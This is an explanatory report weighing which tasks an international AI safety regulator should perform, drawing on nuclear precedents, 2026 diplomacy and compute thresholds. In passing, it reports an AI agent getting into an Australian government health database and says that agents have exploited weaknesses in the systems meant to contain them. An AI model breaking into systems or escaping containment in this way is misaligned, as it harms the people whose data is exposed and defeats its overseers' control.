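# Which functions an international AI safety regulator should perform

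## What an international AI regulator would be, and the nuclear bodies it is compared with

An international AI safety regulator would be a body that states create by agreement to reduce the dangers of the most advanced artificial intelligence. As of December 2026, none exists. No worldwide organisation can tell an AI company what it may build, check whether a government is keeping a promise about AI, or issue safety rules that developers everywhere must follow. In the second half of 2026, the leaders of about twenty countries, the UN Secretary-General and the heads of leading AI companies all called for such a body or for parts of one. They had different functions in mind, which matters because a body that writes technical standards needs different powers, staff and money from one that inspects data centres.

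People who discuss an international AI regulator usually compare it to a nuclear body, and "an IAEA for AI" has become the stock phrase. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 and is based in Vienna. The phrase is less clear than it sounds, because nuclear energy has two quite different kinds of overseer, and several of the powers people attribute to the IAEA belong to the other kind.

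### Models, training runs and data centres

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest so far reached. A program that only plays chess is not a frontier model, however well it plays, because its capability is not general. Frontier models write software, answer scientific questions and, when they run as "agents", carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision.

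A developer makes such a model in a training run, a computation that can last for months. Chips process enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The result is a large file of weights.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that the run takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at best, and a large training run gets perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, a hundred thousand H100s perform about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second and finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, so a chip that works twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

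An AI data centre is the building or campus that houses the chips, with their power supply and cooling. A hundred thousand H100 chips need well over 100 megawatts, as much as a small city. Sites of that size are few and conspicuous, which is one reason people began comparing AI to nuclear technology. But the file containing a model's weights is inconspicuous, and anyone who obtains it can make more copies. Millions of people can also use the model over the internet without having the file.

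Harm from a frontier model crosses borders more easily than harm from a reactor accident, which distance and weather limit even when fallout spreads abroad, as it did from Chernobyl in 1986. Somebody can misuse a model to cause catastrophe anywhere, whether a company builds it in San Francisco or Shenzhen, as the commentary *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) put it before the two presidents met in May. A model can also cause harm abroad without a human culprit. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent belonging to the American company OpenAI had got into a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an account of that month's UN meetings.

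Very few countries have the power to prevent such harm. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UN's new scientific panel on AI showing that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Australia can regulate AI on its own territory, but it has no right to inspect a training run in Texas. The basic case for an international body is that countries bear risks they cannot control, though this does not by itself settle which tasks the body should have.

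### The IAEA and the national nuclear regulators

Suppose an electricity company in a country without nuclear weapons wants to build a reactor. It applies to its national regulator. The United States has the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress created in 1974, Britain has the Office for Nuclear Regulation, and other countries with reactors have their own regulators. The regulator's engineers review the design and the safety analysis, and the company may not operate the reactor without a licence. Once the plant is running, the regulator keeps inspecting it. The NRC stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States, and it can fine the operator, demand changes or order the reactor to shut down.

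The IAEA does not license reactors and cannot close them. Its first major job is to verify that nuclear material in peaceful use stays in peaceful use. The government declares what material it has and where, and the agency's inspectors check its records against the material itself, using measurements, seals and cameras. The IAEA would try to trace a missing fuel assembly, but would leave a badly maintained pump to the national regulator.

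The agency's second job is to publish safety standards, which range from short statements of principle to detailed guides. The standards bind member states only in projects that the agency takes part in or assists, but many national regulators build them into their own rules. The IAEA also organises peer reviews, in which experts from several countries examine another country's regulator at that country's invitation and make non-binding recommendations.

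Nuclear specialists distinguish between safeguards, safety and security, which people often confuse in ordinary speech. *Safeguards* are checks that nobody diverts a controlled material or activity to a forbidden use, and the suspect is normally the state itself. *Safety* means preventing accidents, such as those caused by equipment failure or operator error. *Security* means protecting against people who intend harm, such as thieves and saboteurs. In AI, a government that secretly trained a larger model than a treaty allowed would pose a safeguards problem, a model that did damage through a flaw in its training would pose a safety problem, and hackers who stole a model's weights would pose a security problem. Safety and security are harder to separate in AI than in a power station because AI agents, unlike reactors, have exploited weaknesses in the systems meant to contain them.

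In writing about AI, "safeguards" usually means protective measures of any sort. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) uses the word this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency would class much of what the Secretary-General wanted as safety standards rather than safeguards.

A person who asks for an IAEA for AI might want inspectors who check on governments, a publisher of good practice, or an authority that decides whether a company may release its next model. The IAEA does only the first two. The confusion comes from the third, which is the job of a national regulator like the NRC. No international equivalent of the NRC exists for nuclear power either.

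The nuclear arrangement is awkward to copy for AI because the IAEA can leave licensing to national regulators. The United States, where most of the computing power is, has little of this national regulation for AI. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and Tanner and colleagues note that it expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. An international body that only set standards and ran peer reviews would therefore have no American licensing authority to review.

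The other difficulty is that nuclear inspections are not mandatory for every state. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges states without nuclear weapons to put all their peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The five weapon states that the treaty recognises, including the United States and China, accept inspections voluntarily and only at facilities they choose to list. An AI treaty that copied this arrangement would let those two countries choose which of their facilities could be inspected, though they hold about nine-tenths of the computing power in the panel's count.

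### The diplomatic record to December 2026

AI was a marginal subject at the United Nations until recently. Four years ago, five delegations raised it in the General Assembly's annual debate; in September 2026, 128 of 194 did, more than spoke about climate change, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

The plainest request for a new institution, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), came on 21 September, just before that debate opened. It carries 22 signatures, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Norway and Finland led it, and the signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The list as first published does not include the United States, China, Britain, France, India or Japan.

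The leaders ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could write standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models pass certain capability thresholds. The first two tasks correspond fairly well to the IAEA's two jobs, but the third has no close nuclear counterpart. The leaders don't propose licensing. They do want "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but they list it among the things companies should do and don't say who would make it mandatory. They ask states only to explore creating the institution, and offer no budget, date or draft treaty.

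President Trump used the General Assembly week to reject any international scheme to govern AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on AI, so he is not a neutral source, but the administration's own statements are consistent with his account. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France, which had called the meeting, argued that AI spreads expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, which would bring the subject within the Council's remit. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance",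 as the Center on International Cooperation recorded.

American companies took a different line from their government at the same meeting. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Council he wanted common standards for testing models and assessing their risks, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He also asked for governments to report incidents to each other rapidly.

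The United States has been readier to deal with China directly. Xi Jinping visited Washington that same week, and The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described him urging AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on 25 September that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. In statements published as the summit ended, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The dialogue is a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text, after the president's preferred name for the technology, and an "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese text, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

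US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that, a week later, no public statement had explained who would staff the planned channel between them or what would follow an alert.

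Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters, published by AsiaOne, 2026). He added that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement, and in the same interview he called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It is a promise about the use of AI in war, and nobody has proposed a way to check it. An incident channel is more useful here because a regulator would need one, but a telephone line between two governments leaves out everyone else who might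 be harmed.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Tanner and colleagues report. Shanghai is its provisional seat. The signed agreement puts it further along than any of the other new bodies, whereas the leaders' institution has only an invitation to explore the idea. Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation, and their description doesn't mention verification or licensing. In June the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-driven growth, and the US-led Pax Silica initiative, which concerns supply chains for chips and minerals, reached 24 signatories. The camps overlap, since Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan all joined Pax Silica that month and then signed the leaders'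 call in September.

The UN's own efforts are broader and slower. All 193 member states had a seat at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The 40-member scientific panel presented its first report there, and its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. In the written consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, and anyone drafting a mandate will have to deal with that split.

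On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, asked member states to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country could put these into practice, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He asked for it within a year, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. Most of the list is standards work like the IAEA's. "Oversight of advanced AI models" could go much further, up to the kind of control the NRC has over reactors, and Guterres did not say which body would exercise it. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados,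 was more specific. When asked, she agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency.

A vote in the same week showed some of the obstacles. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft affirming the UN's role in convening discussions on non-military AI in development. The count was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States may want the UN kept out of AI, but the 57 opponents also included Norway, which had helped to lead the September call for an international institution. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. The vote is therefore weak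 evidence of how many states would support a regulator, though it suggests that a dispute over process can easily divide those that would.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his one-year deadline will pass to his successor. The Global Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, its last session under its present mandate.

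## Deciding which tasks need an international body

Most AI rules don't need an international body. A government can decide for itself whether schools may use chatbots or how a bank must explain a refused loan, and if it decides badly, most of the harm falls on its own citizens. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, list the usual reasons for regulating AI internationally. AI harms cross borders, and competition between states can lead them to neglect safety. Checking compliance also requires cooperation because the supply chain for AI hardware is global.

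Policymakers can use these reasons to test any proposed task by asking whether the harm it addresses crosses borders, whether rival states need assurance about each other, and whether separate national action would fail.

A cross-border harm does not by itself justify an international body, because countries may be able to protect themselves. If an AI system makes it easier to find flaws in hospital software, each government can order its own hospitals to repair them. Governments' need for assurance about each other matters mostly for deciding what powers the body should have. Suppose two governments would both like to delay a training run until testing is finished, but each fears that the other will carry on. They need somebody to check that both are waiting, and a better testing manual won't do that. A small country whose officials don't know how to test a model may need only the manual.

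### Applying the test

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) list eight functions that an international body might perform. Four concern research and technology: safety research, building agreement about risks, developing frontier AI, and giving countries access to it. The other four are setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The group, which included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, judged which functions would serve which goals. It marked standards as useful for harmonising regulation and for safe development, but not for managing geopolitical rivalry. It gave monitoring a "yes" for managing rivalry and a "maybe" for safe development.

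*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them into seven models, which overlap heavily with the eight functions but add emergency response. The agency proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) has just three tasks: developing standards, monitoring and inspecting, and promoting research and access. Joint research and shared access mainly spread benefits, and they matter to a regulator chiefly because they give countries a reason to join. The table applies the test to the remaining tasks and to two others that people often propose or fear.

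| Task | Does the harm cross borders? | Do rivals need assurance? | Would separate national action fail? | Where the task belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence about risks | Yes | Partly | Partly, since rivals distrust each other's findings | International |
| Writing safety standards for frontier models | Yes | A little | Partly, since weak rules in one country expose others | International, with national regulators applying them |
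| Helping countries apply the standards | Yes | A little | Yes, where a country lacks expertise | International |
| Warning other countries of serious incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | International |
| Checking that states keep agreed limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | International, once there are limits to check |
| Controlling chips and other inputs | Yes | Yes | Partly, since a few supplier countries can act together | International if the aim is mutual assurance |
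| Licensing individual models | Yes | Sometimes | Not where the national regulator is competent | National |
| Deciding what an AI may say | Sometimes | No | No | National |

Incident warnings are the clearest case of a task that needs an international body. A government whose company has lost control of an AI agent has reasons to keep quiet, and other countries the agent could harm can't prepare if they don't know about it. States set a precedent in 1986, after Chernobyl, when they adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Still, a warning may arrive too late to be much use, and Maas and Villalobos doubt that countries could coordinate fast enough against a dangerous system already in use.

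Countries can write their own standards, which weakens the case for common ones. The better reason to have common standards is that people everywhere can use a model released under one country's weak rules. A lesser reason is the expense of complying with a dozen national rulebooks. Belfield points out that companies don't want to give each government slightly different information. Rivals also already cooperate on standards. Maas and Villalobos cite research by von Ingersleben, who found that American and Chinese specialists readily work together on technical AI standards, although their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones.

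Controlling chips is a borderline case. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands could restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China without an international body because so few countries supply them. But those controls help one side against the other and give China no assurances. If each side is to know how the other uses its chips, someone both sides accept has to monitor that use.

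Licensing is the hardest task to classify. A competent national regulator could license models as it licenses reactors, so the task fails the test. The United States has no such regulator for AI, so national action is failing there, but an international licensing body would need American consent to operate in the country. A government that refuses to license its own companies is unlikely to let an international body do it. Some people have proposed such a body anyway. Maas and Villalobos describe a plan by Rumman Chowdhury for a global authority that could demand changes to generative AI models or halt their use.

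Even the tasks that need an international body need it only for a small class of systems. Billions of people use AI, but Ho and colleagues think an international body should concentrate on advanced systems that pose significant global risks. They admit that this class is hard to define, since last year's frontier model may already be outdated and widely available.

### Acheson and Lilienthal's answer in 1946

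The American government faced much the same question just after the Second World War, when it alone had the atomic bomb. A committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. They were David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority and chaired the group, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and three industrial executives. They visited the bomb factories, worked for seven weeks, and in March 1946 published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

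The consultants unanimously rejected the obvious plan, which was to outlaw the bomb, let each country develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes, and send inspectors to check for cheating. They explained that the peaceful and military uses of atomic energy require much of the same work. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to watch everything and guess at intentions.

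The practical problems of inspection were just as bad. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. Those inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. Few able engineers would want what the consultants called an "immense and dreary task". An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the technology, and it would struggle to find a secret factory that worked on a principle its staff didn't know. Each country, suspicious of the others, would be tempted to start its own secret programme.

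*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should carry out dangerous activities itself. It classed an activity as dangerous if it helped to solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw materials, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in sufficient quality and quantity, and turning them into a weapon. Only the Authority would therefore mine and enrich uranium, produce plutonium and research atomic explosives. Countries and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and, with some supervision, operate certain power reactors.

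This division made inspection much easier. If only the Authority may enrich uranium, anyone else's enrichment plant is a violation, whatever its owner plans to do with the uranium. The consultants thought inspection was vital, but wanted inspectors to have fewer things to look for and a simpler question to answer.

They also argued against giving the Authority every task. A complete monopoly would irritate the countries under it and encourage the same suspicion and deceit as a system that relied only on inspection. It would also cut off the Authority's experts from those outside. They expected the line between dangerous and safe tasks to move, so the Authority would need enough expertise to keep redrawing it.

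They were right to worry about the line, because they had put part of it in the wrong place. They had counted some large power reactors as safe because they assumed the fuel could be "denatured", or treated so that it could not be used in bombs without a major technical effort. Zaidi and Dafoe's history of the plan, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), notes that denaturing in this sense turned out to be technically impossible.

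The argument against relying on inspection applies well to AI. A training run for a model that will help doctors can use the same chips and electricity as one for a model that will help build weapons, and often it is the same model. Inspectors could check whether a run was larger than a treaty allowed, but not whether it was peaceful.

An equivalent of uranium is harder to find in AI. The consultants were confident that their problem was limited in scope because no other natural material could sustain a chain reaction. The closest equivalent is a large concentration of computing power, but Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. An AI authority would therefore have to revise its threshold for regulation far more often than an atomic one.

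### The Baruch Plan and why it failed

Bernard Baruch, a financier and the US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American proposal on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority and the division between dangerous and safe activities, but added punishment for violations. His speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), listed offences ranging from illegal possession of a bomb to interference with the Authority's work, and called for penalties as immediate and certain as possible. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the Soviet Union, would lose their veto in these cases. Baruch argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, too little time for long debates.

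Zaidi and Dafoe identify two further changes. Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private industry, and he wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. The survey would have made the Soviet Union reveal secrets early, while the United States kept its bombs until the system of control was working. If the Americans had lost interest halfway through, they could have left having given up very little.

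The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a proposal that reversed the order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States found this just as unacceptable. When Baruch's plan came to a vote in December, ten countries supported it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

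*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, attributes the Baruch Plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That was one cause, but Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world and distrusted each other, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet bomb programme continued throughout and produced its first test in August 1949.

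Sovereignty also can't explain the disagreement over the order of steps. Even a government willing to share control of atomic energy might have refused to disclose its secrets first and trust its rival to disarm later. The long quarrel over the veto probably mattered less than it seemed to at the time because, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war.

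The IAEA eventually began work with much less power than either plan would have given the Authority. Countries kept their own plants and the agency inspected them, an arrangement quite close to the one the consultants had thought hopeless. It has worked better than they expected. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) opposes copying the IAEA but calls its inspections extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. But the IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, and it never had to stop the United States and the Soviet Union from racing each other, the problem that worried the consultants. An AI body that had to restrain the United States and China would face the same harder problem that the planners faced in 1946.

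### How much power the body should have

Present proposals run from a forum with no clear means of enforcement to an authority that could stop AI development altogether.

In the *Financial Times* in early July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum on AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the United States would lead the forum, which would set accepted standards and provide impartial expert analysis of AI systems' capabilities and dangers. Countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology. Altman thought the forum could also protect AI companies from commercial pressure to race unsafely, but how it would enforce its rules remained open.

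A forum is attractive because governments could set one up quickly, without first agreeing on inspections. It would perform the first two tasks in the table, and access to American AI might give countries a strong reason to join. It would do less to reassure America's rivals, since China has little reason to believe that a body led by its main competitor would be impartial. Without inspectors, the forum also could not tell Washington what was happening in Chinese data centres.

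Chesterman and Hall (2026) replied within days, in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, that Altman had left out the United Nations. Both had served on the UN's advisory body on AI, and they want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in which every country can have a say. It would maintain a shared base of evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments build up their own regulators. They say it would not license every model. Its functions would be fairly close to those of Altman's forum, and the main disagreement is over who runs it. They would begin with a coalition of willing countries so that neither the United States nor China could delay its launch.

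OpenAI itself had once asked for something much stronger. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two co-founders wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at most things. The international authority they described would have more power over AI systems than the IAEA has over reactors. Above a threshold of capability or computing power, it could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how widely companies deployed them.

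The statement also proposed limits on the authority's role. The authority should concentrate on existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, and let countries decide issues such as what an AI may say. Companies and open-source projects working below the threshold should face no international licences or audits. These limits pass the test well. Countries disagree deeply about acceptable speech, and an agency that had to rule on it would soon lose the support it needed for its work on catastrophic risks. The limits would also have suited OpenAI, since the company said its systems at the time carried risks comparable to those of other internet technologies.

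By July 2026, Altman's proposal no longer included inspections or limits on deployment, at least as *SiliconANGLE* reported it. He brought back some of the checking in September, when he told the Security Council that common testing standards should let countries verify compliance. OpenAI may still have the same final goal, because the authority it proposed in 2023 was meant for future systems and the forum is for existing ones. But since 2023, its proposals for an international body have become milder while frontier models have become far more capable.

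Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes an agency that would both write standards and check that countries follow them. He reasons that governments won't hold their own companies to strict rules if they suspect other countries of undercutting them. Monitoring would start with remote checks on whether chips were being used for undeclared training runs, and might later include data centre inspections. To give countries a reason to join and accept monitoring, he would let only those with a certified system of regulation import the most advanced chips.

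Belfield's proposal resembles the IAEA more than the others do, and it fits the test closely, but it depends on national regulation that may not exist. When he wrote in September 2024, he could describe frontier regulation as US government policy, but the US framework is now voluntary. His chip rule also depends on exporters, and it would do little to constrain the United States, which designs most of the chips.

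Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the largest models and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that has long warned about superintelligence, would not wait for the audit. Its draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt the advance of dangerous AI capabilities until development could go ahead without catastrophic risk. People could still use today's safe applications. Scher explained in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), that an international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some kinds of research.

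ControlAI holds a similar position. Its head, Andrea Miotti, co-wrote an earlier draft treaty for a global moratorium, which borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons (Miotti and Wasil, 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*). In September 2026 he urged governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for another warning (Miotti, 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). He has also proposed essentially the same arrangement as the Atomic Development Authority, in which a single international laboratory would develop the most advanced AI and everyone else would be forbidden to build it.

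The case for a ban depends on how dangerous superhuman AI would be. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that if anyone anywhere builds it with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". If that is true, careful countries' own rules can't protect them while another country carries on, and a forum that publishes good advice is nearly useless. If the worst realistic outcome is a serious accident or cyberattack from which the world recovers, then standards, incident warnings and competent national regulators would provide most of the protection needed, and a ban would give up enormous benefits for little added safety. Disagreements about the regulator's mandate are often disagreements about how severe the danger is.

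A person could accept MIRI's view of the danger and still think a ban would be impossible to enforce. OpenAI argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might not succeed. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but enforcement would still be difficult. Scher himself acknowledges how hard it would be to tell dangerous work from harmless work.

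### The case against the nuclear model

The best-known case against an IAEA for AI came from Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis at Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, in June 2023. They argued that nuclear weapons cannot be made without special materials, and that inspectors can detect even tiny traces of these materials. AI is mostly software with countless ordinary uses, and open-source models spread freely, so in their view nuclear-style safeguards would not work. They also saw no hard evidence that AI threatened human existence, whereas Hiroshima had shown what a nuclear bomb could do. They thought talk of catastrophe distracted people from harms that AI was already causing.

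Other critics object to the comparison for different reasons. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, has likened AI to electricity or the combustion engine, general technologies that spread into everything, rather than to a weapon. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restrictions on the spread of AI would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few hands. They would rather make society resilient, for instance by improving the defences that a misused model would have to get past. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru, in *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), that verifying a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible because developers keep advanced work secret and the technology spreads quickly.

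Belfield offers the best reply to the point about software, proposing that inspectors watch the training run rather than the finished model file. He expected the largest runs in 2030 might need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power. The AI chip supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. He found that many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

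Belfield's reply works for training but not for what comes afterwards, since inspectors can't recover a model's weights once copies have spread. The critics are therefore right about open-source models, and any international check has to come before release. Belfield concedes that his plan would be much less effective if developers found ways to train frontier models with much less computing power or across many scattered sites.

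Events since 2023 have weakened the critics' position on the evidence of danger. AI agents have broken into real systems across borders, including the Australian health database, and Chesterman and Hall now say that the risks are "no longer speculative". But a database intrusion is far less serious than human extinction, so it supports incident reporting and common standards more strongly than it supports a ban.

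Zaidi and Dafoe raise a difficulty that Belfield doesn't answer. Once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security, which eventually made it easier to accept limits. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point in AI where further progress adds little. If each improvement brings a further military or economic advantage, a government gives up more by stopping and has more to fear from a rival that secretly continues. Private companies also lead AI development, which wasn't true of nuclear technology in its first decades, so governments would have to bind firms as well as each other.

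The IAEA also developed slowly. It opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took on its leading role in non-proliferation after the treaty of 1968, and gained much stronger inspection powers in 1997. Maas and Villalobos cite critics who doubt that there will be forty years to repeat this process for AI. Belfield regards gradual growth as a strength of the model, since governments can begin with modest checks and build trust, and he accepts that it may take decades. That approach is sensible if the danger grows slowly, but decades would be too long if superintelligence arrives within a few years.

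Few of these critics want to leave AI entirely to individual countries. Afina and Lewis suggest that an international agency could gather evidence, as the UN's climate panel does, or set standards and revise them regularly, as the International Telecommunication Union does for radio. For the release of AI products, they prefer a national regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. Altman's forum and Chesterman and Hall's agency would do much the same work internationally, so there is wide agreement on evidence and standards. The serious dispute is over inspection and prohibition, because rivals are least willing to accept an outside body for these tasks, even though this is where they most need one.

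## Setting the thresholds that decide who is covered

Once governments have agreed what a regulator should do, they have to decide whom its rules apply to. This is the first decision about proportionality, which means matching the burden of regulation to the size of the risk. Most AI activity should fall outside the rules entirely. A school that uses a chatbot or a hospital that adapts an existing model to read scans should not have to fill in a form to prove that its use of AI is harmless.

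A threshold can exempt nearly all developers because few work at the largest scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, keeps a database of more than 3,700 models. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 publicly known models that probably took at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, less than 1% of the database.

A threshold is a measured level above which an obligation begins. Ideally, the measure would track danger closely, outsiders could check it, and a developer would know before starting work whether its model would exceed the threshold. Nuclear inspectors have a measure that comes close to this ideal, but nobody has found one for AI.

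### The nuclear significant quantity

The IAEA's unit is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235).

These figures are based on physics. A chain reaction continues only if the neutrons released when one atom splits go on to split at least one more, on average. In a small lump of metal, too many neutrons escape through the surface for this to happen. How many escape depends on the metal's density and shape and on the properties of its nuclei, which don't vary by country or change over time. A bare sphere of plutonium needs about 10 kilograms to sustain a reaction. A bomb can use less because explosives compress the metal and a surrounding layer reflects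 neutrons back into it. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms.

Better engineering does reduce the amount of plutonium a weapon needs. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in 1995 that skilled designers could use far less plutonium and that the IAEA should cut its threshold quantities to about an eighth. The agency kept its figures. Even if Cochran and Paine were right, those figures were too high by a factor of only about eight after fifty years of weapon design.

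IAEA inspectors use the significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium, to decide how large a diversion they must be able to detect. It isn't really a coverage threshold, because safeguards apply even to far smaller amounts in countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. The IAEA can cover nearly everything because few organisations hold plutonium, whereas an AI regulator needs a threshold mainly to exclude people from coverage.

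### Training compute

Most AI laws and treaty proposals base their thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For the usual kind of language model, this is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text, so a developer can calculate it before training starts. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Belfield adds that developers above a high threshold can afford the scrutiny, since compliance would cost a small fraction of what they spend on training.

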